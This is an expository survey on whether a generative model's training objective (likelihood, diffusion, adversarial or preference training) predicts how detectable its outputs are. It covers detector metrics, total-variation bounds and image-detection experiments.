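# Does a generator's training objective predict how detectable its outputs are?

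## Training objectives, detectors and what "detectable" means

Generative models, or generators, are programs that learn from examples to produce new images, sound or text. Detectors are programs that estimate whether an item came from such a model or from a camera, a microphone or a human writer. Every generator has a training objective, a quantity that training raises or lowers by adjusting the model's internal numbers. One generator learns to match a body of data, another to fool a classifier, and another to please human raters. Their outputs carry artifacts, which are statistical features that differ from those of real data. The question is whether a generator's objective predicts which artifacts remain and who can find them.

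Two versions of Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, show why a generator's training objective might predict how detectable its outputs are. The base model has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. The instruct version started as the same network and then went through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave both versions opening sentences by human authors and ran the continuations through commercial detectors. One detector, GPTZero, put the probability of human authorship at 96.7% for the base model and 30.3% for the instruct version. The two versions have the same architecture and size but different training objectives. However, post-training also adds new data, so the objective alone may not explain the gap, and the results come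 from particular detectors as they were in 2026.

### What each kind of training rewards

Likelihood training rewards a model for giving high probability to real data. For a language model this mostly means next-token prediction. The model receives a human text up to some point and spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lowering the average loss amounts to lowering the KL divergence between the distribution of real data, $P$, and the model's distribution, $Q$:

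$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log P(x)-\log Q(x)\right]$$

The loss is averaged over real data only, so it heavily penalizes a model for assigning low probability to text people write but does not score the model's own outputs.

Basani and Chen (2025) argue in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* that likelihood training makes machine text predictable. They compared 200 essays by GPT-4-Turbo with 200 human ones and found that the machine essays had lower and less variable surprisal, the negative log-probability of each token under a reference model. But likelihood training raises the probability of human text rather than the model's own output. If a model fitted human writing perfectly and was sampled without adjustment, its surprisal would match that of human text. GPT-4-Turbo is also post-trained, so the differences in surprisal could come from post-training, token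 sampling, or an imperfect fit.

Diffusion models, the usual choice for images, learn to remove noise. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a real image, and the network outputs an estimate $\hat\epsilon$ of that noise. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that the common diffusion losses share one form:

$$\mathcal{L}_w=\tfrac{1}{2}\int w(\lambda)\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

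Here $\lambda$ measures how strong the image is relative to the noise, and $w$ sets the weight of each noise level. With $w=1$, the loss is a bound on the likelihood. *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (2025) notes that practitioners mostly pick other weights because the images look better. The popular "simple" loss gives much less weight than the likelihood bound does to the lowest noise levels, where the network fills in fine detail. In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022) suspect that this lower weighting explains why diffusion images contain too little fine detail. The loss also covers only single denoising steps, whereas generation chains many of them together, so training never evaluates a finished image.

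Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, train a generator and a discriminator together. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator labels real. Unlike likelihood training, this method evaluates the model's own samples. The generator learns about real images only through the discriminator, so any flaw that the discriminator misses goes uncorrected. The generator's outputs would be undetectable if training reached equilibrium, but *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that no GAN of the time had reached it, and that in practice the generator never beat the discriminator.

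Post-training of language models usually begins with instruction tuning, which applies likelihood training again, this time to curated examples of good answers. Preference training then shifts the model toward answers that human raters favour, and reinforcement learning may add other rewards, such as one for solving a mathematics problem. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as text that is helpful, polished and structured, a much narrower range than the web-scale text used in pretraining. Raters score answers by how much they like reading them, not by whether a person would have written them that way.

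Detector-in-the-loop training uses an existing detector's score as a reward or penalty. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the detector usually stays fixed while the generator is trained against it. Features that the detector does not use have no influence on training, so evading it is little evidence that the generator can evade others. A fair test needs a held-out detector, meaning one not used in training.

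Post-hoc editing changes the finished output without changing the generator, for instance by paraphrasing an essay or recompressing a photograph. The edit can remove old artifacts and add new ones.

Deployed systems tend to mix these methods. Latent diffusion, the design behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, trains its denoiser with a diffusion loss but uses an adversarially trained decoder to turn the result into pixels. Ricker and colleagues found GAN-like grid patterns in its images and suspected the decoder, so calling the system a "diffusion model" leaves out the part of its training that may have caused them.

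### How a detector works and how to score it

Most detectors reduce an item to one number and flag the item when the number passes a threshold. Supervised detectors learn to compute this number from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 images, half real photographs and half generated by a single GAN. Zero-shot detectors need no such training. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) explains that, for text, they compute statistics from the probabilities that an off-the-shelf language model assigns to the passage.

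In text, the two families may have more in common than this suggests. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) argues that a supervised detector facing an unfamiliar generator relies mostly on how predictable the text is, a feature the underlying network already represented before it was trained for detection. Such detectors flag polished human prose because it is predictable too.

The most common measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random fake above a random real item. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it overstates how well a detector works in practice, where the user has to pick one. A more practical measure is the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of fakes caught when the threshold wrongly flags one real item in a hundred. In tests by Ricker and colleagues, the best existing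 GAN detector had an average AUROC of 0.914 on images from five diffusion models, but caught only 25.7% of those images at 1% false alarms.

AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate can rank detectors in opposite orders. On RAID, a benchmark of texts from many generators, Jiang and colleagues found that plain likelihood scoring had a higher AUROC than the detector Binoculars (0.781 against 0.719). But at a 5% false alarm rate, likelihood scoring caught 8% of the machine texts and Binoculars caught 37%.

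A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on which real items it is tested on. Smirnov set one detector's threshold for 1% false alarms on reference text, but the detector flagged 40% of formal essays by native English-speaking students. At a stricter threshold, which still caught 90% of the machine text from familiar sources, it flagged 5.5% of the same essays.

Even a true false-positive rate of 1% can mislead when generated texts are rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 texts, or 5%, are generated. A detector that catches 90% of them flags 450, and it also flags 95 of the 9,500 real texts. About one in six of the flagged texts is therefore real. If only 0.5% of the texts were generated, the same detector would make 45 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones.

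### Frozen, retrained and possible detectors

"Detectable" can mean that a frozen detector, never trained on the generator's outputs, identifies them. It can also mean that a detector identifies them after being retrained on samples from that generator, or that some possible detector could, whether or not anyone knows how to build it.

Ricker and colleagues measured the first two on the same images. The frozen detector from Wang and colleagues, trained on GAN images, caught on average 9% of diffusion images at a 1% false alarm rate. The same architecture, retrained on a diffusion model's images, was nearly perfect on new images from that model. So the diffusion images did contain detectable artifacts, but the frozen detector had learned to respond to different ones. Something similar may hold for base language models. Basani and Chen trained one detector on output from every training stage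 of another open model, OLMo-3-7B, and it classified the base model's text with 97% accuracy.

One working detector is enough to show that a generator's outputs can be detected. A failed detector doesn't show that they can't, because a frozen detector may fail only because of its training set, and a retrained one may fail because it had too few samples or too weak a classifier. Proving that some detector could work also doesn't produce one. How well the best possible detector can perform depends on the total variation distance, the largest gap in probability that the real and generated distributions give to any one event, and nobody can compute that for human writing.

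Which claim matters depends on who is trying to detect the outputs. A teacher with a commercial subscription has a frozen detector. A company that can draw unlimited samples from its own model can retrain a detector on them. An investigator facing an unknown generator may have no labelled samples, in which case near-perfect results from retraining are of little use.

### One item or a large batch

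A weak artifact can be enough to identify the source of a thousand texts even if it is useless for judging one. Suppose a phrase appears in 50% of human texts and 55% of generated ones. Seeing it in a single text tells you almost nothing about who wrote it. In 1,000 independent texts, you would expect it in 500 if people wrote them all and 550 if a model did, with a standard deviation of about 16 in either case. The count would therefore usually show which source produced the batch, but if the batch were mixed, you still couldn't tell which texts were generated.

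Longer passages also make detection easier. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) distinguishes the number of tokens a real detector needs within a passage from the number of whole texts an ideal detector needs. For detectors that average a score over tokens, the paper shows that the required length grows with the inverse square of the gap between human and machine scores, so halving the gap quadruples the text needed. It estimates that one simple likelihood detector needs about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine passages at a 5% false alarm rate.

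Wang and colleagues observed that someone spreading a fake usually needs only one image, and can generate many and keep one that the detector misses. A detection rate measured on random samples does not show how often a detector would catch an image selected this way.

### What else differs between two generators

Comparing objectives fairly means holding the rest fixed, and a lot of published comparisons don't.

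Architecture is the first thing to check. The classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on GAN images also detected images from two generators trained without an adversarial objective, with almost no errors. These generators all build images with similar convolution and upsampling steps, so the trace they share probably comes more from the architecture than from the GAN objective.

Training data can affect detectability as much as the training objective does. Ricker and colleagues controlled for this by comparing ten generators trained on the same collection of bedroom photographs. In a side test at a 1% false-alarm rate, the same detector, without retraining, caught 22% of images from a diffusion method called PNDM when the generator was trained on bedrooms and 86% when it was trained on churches.

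Sampling settings are chosen after training and can outweigh its effects. Temperature controls how often a language model picks unlikely tokens. In Smirnov's tests, raising it lowered the average probability that one detector gave of generated text being machine-written from 0.92 to 0.07. Other settings may matter less. When Basani and Chen varied top-p, which cuts off the least likely tokens, from 0.1 to 0.95, their detector's accuracy stayed between 93% and 97%.

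Output length affects the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate. Scores averaged over fewer tokens vary more, so more human texts cross a fixed threshold. Janga and Zhan calculate that if the average human score stays the same, a threshold set for 1% false alarms would give 12.2% on texts a quarter as long. In the example of 10,000 texts, only 28% of flags would then be correct, even if the detector still caught 90% of fakes. Shorter texts can also reduce false alarms. This happened with likelihood scoring, because its average human score is lower on short texts, but the detector missed more fakes.

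Output quality is hard to separate from the training objective because the objective is partly meant to improve quality. Incoherent text is easy to detect, and base models sometimes ramble, so Anand and colleagues filtered out degenerate base-model continuations before comparing them with post-trained ones. They also had to prompt the two versions differently, since base models handle chat instructions badly and assistants given raw text tend to open with pleasantries. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean the comparison reflects slightly more than the difference in objective.

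File format is probably the most damaging confound in image research. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used dataset, had partly learned JPEG compression and image size. The dataset's real images come from JPEG files and its fakes are PNGs. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that this mismatch made one detector appear to improve when the images were compressed. Re-encoding both classes the same way halved the apparent gain, and a single old generator accounted for nearly all of the rest. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that in another test set, the JPEG header alone separated real from synthetic images. One detector had scored an AUROC of 0.996 on that set, and it is now unclear how much of the score came from artifacts of generation.

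## What mathematics says about the best possible detector

Mismatched file formats and unusual test sets can distort a real detector's score, but they don't matter when the question is how well any detector could possibly do. Suppose real items come from a distribution $P$ and generated ones from a distribution $Q$, both kinds are equally common, and the detector knows both distributions exactly. Its best rule is to flag an item as generated whenever the item is more probable under $Q$ than under $P$. It will still make mistakes, because some items can come from either source.

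### The cap on every detector

Total variation distance (TV) measures how little the two distributions overlap:

$$TV(P,Q)=\max_A\,\lvert P(A)-Q(A)\rvert=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x\lvert P(x)-Q(x)\rvert$$

Here $A$ ranges over all sets of items. The items that a detector flags form one such set, so $Q(A)$ is its detection rate and $P(A)$ is its false-alarm rate. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector with 1% false alarms catches at most 21% of fakes. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the same limit as a lowest possible average error of $(1-TV)/2$, which is 40% for a TV of 0.2, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

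Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this limit into a cap on AUROC. AUROC also equals the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The curve can't run more than TV above the diagonal and can't go above 1, so

$$\text{AUROC}\le\tfrac{1}{2}+TV-\tfrac{TV^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated outputs is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Catching 90% of fakes with a 1% false alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, which means the two distributions hardly overlap.

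Many pairs of distributions with a TV of 0.2 don't allow an AUROC of 0.68. A detector reaches 0.68 only if its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by the full 0.2 at almost every threshold, and a TV of 0.2 guarantees that gap at only one. One such threshold is enough for an AUROC of 0.60, so the best detector's AUROC is between 0.60 and 0.68.

Nobody can compute TV for human writing, so Sadasivan and colleagues estimated a cruder version. They sorted all tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. The estimated distance shrank as the models grew, at every sequence length they tried. Merging tokens can only hide differences, so the true distances are probably larger. The trend is still what one would expect if a better fit to the data makes text harder to detect. But GPT-2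 is a base model, and the trend need not hold for models with post-training.

### How evidence adds up

The cap depends on how much the detector gets to see at once. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, considered a detector that receives $n$ independent texts, all from the same source. Let $\delta$ be the TV for a single text. Some feature then appears in a share $p$ of human texts and a share $p+\delta$ of generated ones. The detector counts the texts with this feature and flags the whole batch if their share exceeds $p+\delta/2$. The chance of a false alarm is at most

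$$e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

and so is the chance of a miss. For $\delta=0.2$ and $n=200$, this comes to $e^{-4}$, or about 1.8%. A source that no detector could identify from one text with an AUROC above 0.68 becomes almost certain to be identifiable from 200.

The number of texts needed grows quickly as the distributions approach each other. This counting method needs about 230 texts to push both errors below 1% when TV is 0.2, and about 23,000 when TV is 0.02. Now suppose 2% of generated texts contain a phrase that no human ever writes, and the generator matches human writing otherwise. TV is again 0.02, but a batch of 230 generated texts has a 99% chance of containing the phrase. So even when TV is the same, a rare phrase that only the generator uses can be detected with far fewer texts than a slight change in how often a common feature appears.

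Both calculations assume that the texts are independent and that the detector already looks for the right feature. Posts from one account usually share topics and style, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred independent posts. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent texts and found that the number of texts required rises with the strength of the dependence.

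They also tested the idea with a simple classifier based on word counts. Its AUROC was 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. A second passage should help less than that. If the scores were normally distributed, adding two equally informative ones would raise an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81. Pairing the passages may also have changed something else, such as the effective amount of training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a second passage helps than of how much it helps.

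Sadasivan and colleagues were pessimistic about detection, and Chakraborty and colleagues replied that it is nearly always possible. Schnell points out that the results don't conflict. When TV falls, each text provides less evidence, so a detector needs more texts to reach the same accuracy. Schnell adds that more text can never hurt the best possible detector, but its error isn't guaranteed to shrink to zero as a passage grows. That depends on whether the later tokens carry new differences between human and machine writing.

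### What likelihood training guarantees

Likelihood training lowers the KL divergence $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts KL into a cap on TV:

$$TV(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

KL is measured here in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. For a language model, the KL of a whole text is the sum of the average errors at each token. An error of 0.005 nats per token means that the model typically gives the tokens people write a probability about 0.5% too low. Over 200 tokens this adds up to 1 nat, so TV is at most 0.71 and AUROC is at most 0.96, which would still allow a very good detector. Over 2,000 tokens the total is 10 nats and the formula gives a bound of 2.24. TV never exceeds 1, so the inequality doesn't limit the detector at that length.

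Guaranteeing a TV of 0.2 or less over 200 tokens would require an error below 0.0004 nats per token. Developers can't check whether a model meets this standard, because the training loss equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of human text (the part that even a perfect model couldn't predict), and nobody knows that entropy. When the loss drops, KL has fallen by the same amount, but developers can't tell how much remains.

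The inequality holds in only one direction, so a large KL doesn't imply that detection is easy. Suppose people write a certain sentence in one text in a million and a model gives that sentence zero probability. KL is then infinite, but TV can be as low as one in a million.

### How a working detector could lower the loss

Pinsker's inequality covers every conceivable detector, even those nobody could build or run. Researchers have proved more about detectors of limited size. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, argued that raising the likelihood is an efficient way to reduce the same distinguishability that GANs target. They proved this for simple word-sequence models and for neural networks with the usual output layer, using detectors that judge a single next token. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, extended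 the idea to detectors that examine $k$ tokens at a time.

They cut off a real document at some position and continue it for $k$ tokens, either with the original text or with text from the model. A "distinguisher" receives the document's beginning and the $k$ tokens, and outputs 1 (flag) or 0. Its advantage, $\alpha$, is the rate at which it flags the model's continuations minus the rate at which it flags the real ones, averaged over all positions.

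Anyone who has such a distinguisher can use it to improve the model. The recipe is to make flagged continuations less likely:

$$Q'(s\mid\text{prefix})\;\propto\;Q(s\mid\text{prefix})\;e^{-\alpha\,d(s)}$$

Here $s$ is a possible $k$-token continuation and $d(s)$ is 1 if the distinguisher flags it. With an advantage of 0.1, each flagged continuation loses about 10% of its weight relative to unflagged ones. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the proof can't reweight them all at once. Instead, it divides the document into consecutive blocks of $k$ tokens, using whichever of the $k$ possible starting points gives the distinguisher its best performance.

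A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the distinguisher flags a share $f$ of real continuations in a block and a share $f+\alpha$ of the model's. The reweighting itself lowers the average log-probability of the real text by $\alpha f$. But the probabilities must again add up to one, and rescaling them gives back at least $\alpha(f+\alpha)-\alpha^2/2$, because the model had put more weight than it should on flagged continuations. The real text gains at least $\alpha^2/2$ in each block. For the whole document, which has $n$ tokens, Cao and Vempala prove a slightly more cautious guarantee:

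$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q')\;\le\;D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)-\frac{\alpha^2 n}{4k}$$

That reduces the loss by $\alpha^2/4k$ per token. For a distinguisher with a window of $k = 20$ tokens and an advantage of $\alpha = 0.1$, the reduction is at least 0.000125 nats per token.

The next step removes the need to know the distinguisher. Cao and Vempala study recurrent neural networks, which read a text token by token while updating an internal state. They show that the reweighted model is also a recurrent network, only somewhat larger than the original. Suppose a trained network has the lowest loss possible for its size, and the best network of the next size up does barely better. Then no distinguisher can have a substantial advantage, because reweighting with it would produce a slightly larger network with a clearly lower loss. The loss can't keep falling by substantial steps forever, so only a limited number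 of sizes come just before a large drop. A developer who picks the starting size at random from a wide enough range has at least a 90% chance of avoiding those sizes.

This result is the strongest theoretical reason to expect likelihood training to remove artifacts. Training can lower the loss by using any regularity that a small enough detector could exploit, so a fully trained model would already have used it. The result holds for documents of any length, as long as the detector's window stays fixed.

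The theorem doesn't cover transformers, though, and most current language models are transformers. It also requires minimising the loss, which means finding the best of all networks of a given size, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to do that. How many training documents this would take is still an open problem.

The model must also be much bigger than the distinguisher. Its size grows in proportion to $k^2/\epsilon^4$ times the sum of the distinguisher's size and $k$, where $\epsilon$ is the advantage to rule out. For a 20-token window and an advantage of 0.1, $k^2/\epsilon^4$ is four million, before any constants. So the theorem mostly applies to detectors that are tiny compared with the generator, and it doesn't cover a large classifier that a company retrains on its own model's output.

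Computing time is another obstacle, because the reweighted model has to go through every possible $k$-token continuation, and its running time can grow exponentially with the window. Cao and Vempala suspect that this is unavoidable for some kinds of text, such as documents that state a large number followed by its prime factors. A small program can check the factors by multiplying them and testing that each is prime, but no known fast program can find them. A generator that has to answer quickly would therefore make errors that a simple detector could catch.

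In the theorem, "real" text also means text drawn from the training distribution. If a model matched a large scrape of the web perfectly, its output would still be easy to pick out from a pile of student essays, because most of the web doesn't read like a student essay.

### What adversarial training guarantees

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved a comparable result for GANs. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator gives each item $x$ the score

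$$D^*(x)=\frac{P(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)}$$

which is the probability that $x$ is real if both kinds are equally common. Flagging everything with a score below one half is exactly the rule of the best possible detector. Against this discriminator, the generator's loss becomes $-\log 4+2\,JSD(P,Q)$. The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, $M=(P+Q)/2$:

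$$JSD(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. Applying Pinsker's inequality to both of its KL terms gives $TV\le\sqrt{2\,JSD}$, where TV is the total variation distance. Adversarial training therefore also lowers an upper bound on detectability, provided the discriminator is perfect.

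Likelihood and adversarial training have the same ideal optimum, $Q=P$, where TV is zero and no detector can do better than guessing. Steganography uses the same condition to define perfect secrecy for hidden messages. The training objective can therefore predict artifacts only through the errors that remain when training falls short of this optimum.

Goodfellow and colleagues assumed models with unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, calls the result the "clean population story" and notes that real training uses small batches of examples and networks of limited size.

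Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that GANs can be very far from the ideal even when their images look good. A GAN typically turns a short list of random numbers into an image with many more pixel values, so its possible outputs form a thin surface within the space of all images. Real images seem to lie on a thin surface too. Two such surfaces will almost always miss each other or cross only along a negligible part, as two sheets of paper cross along a line. Then a perfect discriminator exists, TV is 1, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum, however close together the surfaces lie.

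To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained an early image GAN called DCGAN, froze its generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps. This happened even when the generator had trained for 25 passes through the data and its samples looked remarkably good. A newly trained detector could therefore identify all the GAN's outputs, even though the generator's training objective rewards fooling a detector.

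The geometric argument depends on how a generator is built, not on its training objective. It applies to any network that expands a short list of random numbers into a much larger output, including one trained for likelihood. Latent diffusion models expand a compact representation into pixels, so the argument applies to them too. It normally doesn't apply to language models, because they give every token at least a tiny probability and can in principle produce any text. The theorem also treats pixel values as infinitely precise. Saved images have a limited number of brightness levels, so a theoretically perfect discriminator might depend on differences that are lost when the image is saved. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem of how well a detector that someone could build would work.

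### Errors visible in one item and errors visible only in bulk

TV measures how much two distributions differ, but not what kind of error causes the difference. Two imaginary text generators show why the kind matters. One produces human-like text half the time and junk that no person would write the other half. The other produces only normal text, but covers just half the range of human writing.

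| | Generator with junk | Generator with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUROC of the best detector | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best detection rate at 1% false alarms | about 50% | 2% |
| $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ | 0.69 nats | infinite |
| $JSD(P,Q)$ | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The two generators are equally detectable by TV and AUROC. But one text is often enough to identify the generator with junk, while no single text from the generator with gaps looks suspicious. The best detector can only determine that a text falls in the half of the range that the generator covers, as half of all human texts do. Ten texts from one source are much more informative, because a human writer who samples the full range would produce ten texts in that half in only one of 1,024 batches on average.

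KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence weight these errors differently. The likelihood loss is averaged over real data only, so it penalises gaps without limit but, as Arjovsky and Bottou also point out, hardly penalises junk. If 5% of a model's outputs were junk, the loss would rise by only about 0.05 nats per text, or less than 0.0003 nats per token in 200-token texts. A likelihood-trained model with too little capacity to fit everything should therefore tend to cover too much, leaving errors that show up in individual outputs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for the two generators, so the ideal form of adversarial training favours neither kind of error.

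A real GAN uses a limited discriminator, which makes it much easier for differences between generated and real data to go undetected. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) replaced the usual distances between distributions with neural net distance, which counts only the differences a discriminator of a given size can detect. They show that this distance can be close to zero even when the distributions are very far apart.

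The reason is the same one that keeps a classifier from overfitting when it has enough data. Suppose a generator only replays a fixed collection of real images. If the collection has at least roughly $p/\epsilon^2$ images, times a logarithmic factor, where $p$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the discriminator, then no setting of those parameters can separate the collection from real images in general by more than a small margin $\epsilon$. For a discriminator with a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 million images or more, a tiny fraction of all the photographs that could exist.

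A detector that stored this generator's whole collection of photographs could in principle recognise every output, so the total variation distance (TV) between generated and real images is close to 1. A detector that looks for artifacts would find none, because each image is a real photograph, and no discriminator of the size used in training could detect the outputs either.

The theorem shows that such a solution exists and that the training objective doesn't rule it out. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested whether GANs reach such a solution in practice, using the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a generator has about $N$ distinct outputs, a duplicate becomes likely in a sample of about $\sqrt{N}$. Arora and Zhang drew batches of generated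 faces, used a program to select the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and checked those pairs for duplicates by eye.

For DCGAN, a batch of about 400 faces contained near-duplicates at least half the time. This suggests fewer than $400^2$, or 160,000, distinct faces, while the training set had more than 200,000 photographs. The duplicates didn't closely match any training image, so the model hadn't simply memorised its data. ALI, a GAN with a different design, needed batches of about 1,000, which suggests around a million faces. When the researchers enlarged DCGAN's discriminator and kept everything else fixed, the estimated variety grew almost in proportion and then levelled off, much as the theory predicts.

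The test depends on human judgement of what counts as a duplicate, and a single face that the generator produces very often could cause repeats even if the rest were highly varied. Arora and Zhang also tried the test on a variational autoencoder, a likelihood-based model, but its faces were too blurry for them to tell whether two were the same, so they could not compare the objectives directly. The blur is consistent with the theory, which predicts that likelihood training leaves flaws a viewer can notice in a single image.

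Adversarial training leaves flaws in individual images as well as gaps. The fresh discriminator in Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment separated DCGAN's images from real ones using individual images, and later GANs also leave measurable traces in single images. The theory predicts that GANs are prone to an extra kind of error that their own discriminators are poorly suited to detecting, but it doesn't predict that their individual images will be free of such traces.

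### What the proofs leave open

All the favourable guarantees describe a minimum of the training objective that real training may never reach. Developers stop when the budget runs out or when further improvement is no longer worth the cost. Some KL divergence remains, and the theory bounds its total but doesn't predict how it is distributed. It may be spread thinly over every token or concentrated in a few strange habits that any reader would notice.

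Human writing also has no single distribution for a model to match. Schnell replaces $P$ with a family of distributions, one for each kind of writer and setting, and $Q$ with another family, because a model's output changes with its version, prompt and fine-tuning. A general-purpose detector has to work for every combination. Schnell illustrates this with a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. The essays now contained AI writing, but they were also less predictable. A large TV between one group of writers and one model therefore doesn't prevent false alarms for other writers.

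Sampling settings can make a model's text detectable even if training has fitted the model perfectly to human writing. Suppose a model matched human writing exactly, but its operator used top-p sampling that removed 2% of the probability at each token. Generated text would never contain a removed token, while a human text of 200 tokens would have about a 2% chance of avoiding them all. A detector with access to the model, the prompt and the setting could therefore catch every generated text of that length at a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Most detectors lack that access, which may be one reason changing top-p made so little difference to the detector that Basani and Chen tested.

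Post-training departs further, because it no longer aims to match human data. Preference training reweights a model's outputs, much like the step in Cao and Vempala's proof, but the weights come from what raters like instead of what a distinguisher flags. The training therefore doesn't push outputs toward human text, and KL can rise while the reward improves. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the drift but doesn't reverse it. Without this penalty, a model that perfectly maximised its raters' scores could give the same top-rated answer to a question every time, and anyone who had seen that answer once could recognise it.

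## Images and audio from generators trained on the same data

Only experiments can show whether likelihood and adversarial training leave different artifacts in practice. The best-known early experiment suggested that the objective hardly matters. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect images from a GAN called ProGAN, then tested it on 11 generators, including ProGAN. Its average precision was 98.9% on CRN and 99.5% on IMLE, which were both trained with a perceptual loss instead of a discriminator, and 88.2% on BigGAN, which was trained with a discriminator. A perceptual loss compares generated and real images through the features that a pretrained classifier extracts from them. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, and guessing gives about 50% here.

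Those figures come from a detector trained on randomly blurred and compressed images. Without the blurring and compression, it scored 93.5% on CRN and 90.3% on IMLE, but only 72.2% on BigGAN and 67.0% on GauGAN, another GAN. Sharing an objective with ProGAN evidently didn't make a generator easier to detect. But the generators were trained on different images, and CRN and IMLE produced scenes from a video game, so the content may have affected the scores.

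### Ten generators and one set of bedrooms

Diffusion models did not fit this pattern. Ricker and colleagues compared five GANs and five diffusion models, all trained on the LSUN Bedroom dataset, using 10,000 images from each model. The table shows how well the best frozen detector they tried, which was trained on ProGAN images, performed on each generator. FID is a standard quality score that compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

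| Generator | Family | FID | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | GAN | 8.34 | 100.0% |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 100.0% |
| ProjectedGAN | GAN | 1.52 | 99.3% |
| Diffusion-StyleGAN2 | GAN | 3.65 | 100.0% |
| Diffusion-ProjectedGAN | GAN | 1.43 | 99.2% |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 6.36 | 39.1% |
| IDDPM | Diffusion | 4.24 | 25.7% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 1.90 | 5.2% |
| PNDM | Diffusion | 5.68 | 16.6% |
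| LDM | Latent diffusion | 2.95 | 42.1% |

(The two GANs with "Diffusion" in their names add noise during training but are otherwise ordinary GANs.)

Image quality doesn't explain the gap. The two ProjectedGANs have better FIDs than every diffusion model, yet the detector caught 99% of their images. DDPM has a worse FID than four of the five GANs, and the detector missed most of its images. Detection rates for the diffusion models range from 5% to 42%, so the type of generator alone predicts them only roughly.

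A detector trained on a GAN has an advantage on other GANs. Retraining on a single generator made detection nearly perfect for both families, so Ricker and colleagues also pooled the generators by family and tested each detector on the other family. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector trained on all five GANs detected 26.34% of diffusion images, while the one trained on all five diffusion models detected 94.26% of GAN images.

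They attribute this asymmetry to two kinds of artifact in GAN images, some specific to GANs and others shared with diffusion images. The GAN-specific artifacts are easier to learn, so a detector trained on GAN images relies on them and fails when they are missing. A detector trained on diffusion images can learn only the shared artifacts, which also appear in GAN images.

Results from a much weaker detector support this reading. Ricker and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on small grey crops from the centre of each image. With the best choice of input for each generator, it averaged 90.9% accuracy on GANs and 63.1% on diffusion models. GANs are therefore far easier for a simple classifier to detect, even though a retrained neural network detects both about equally well.

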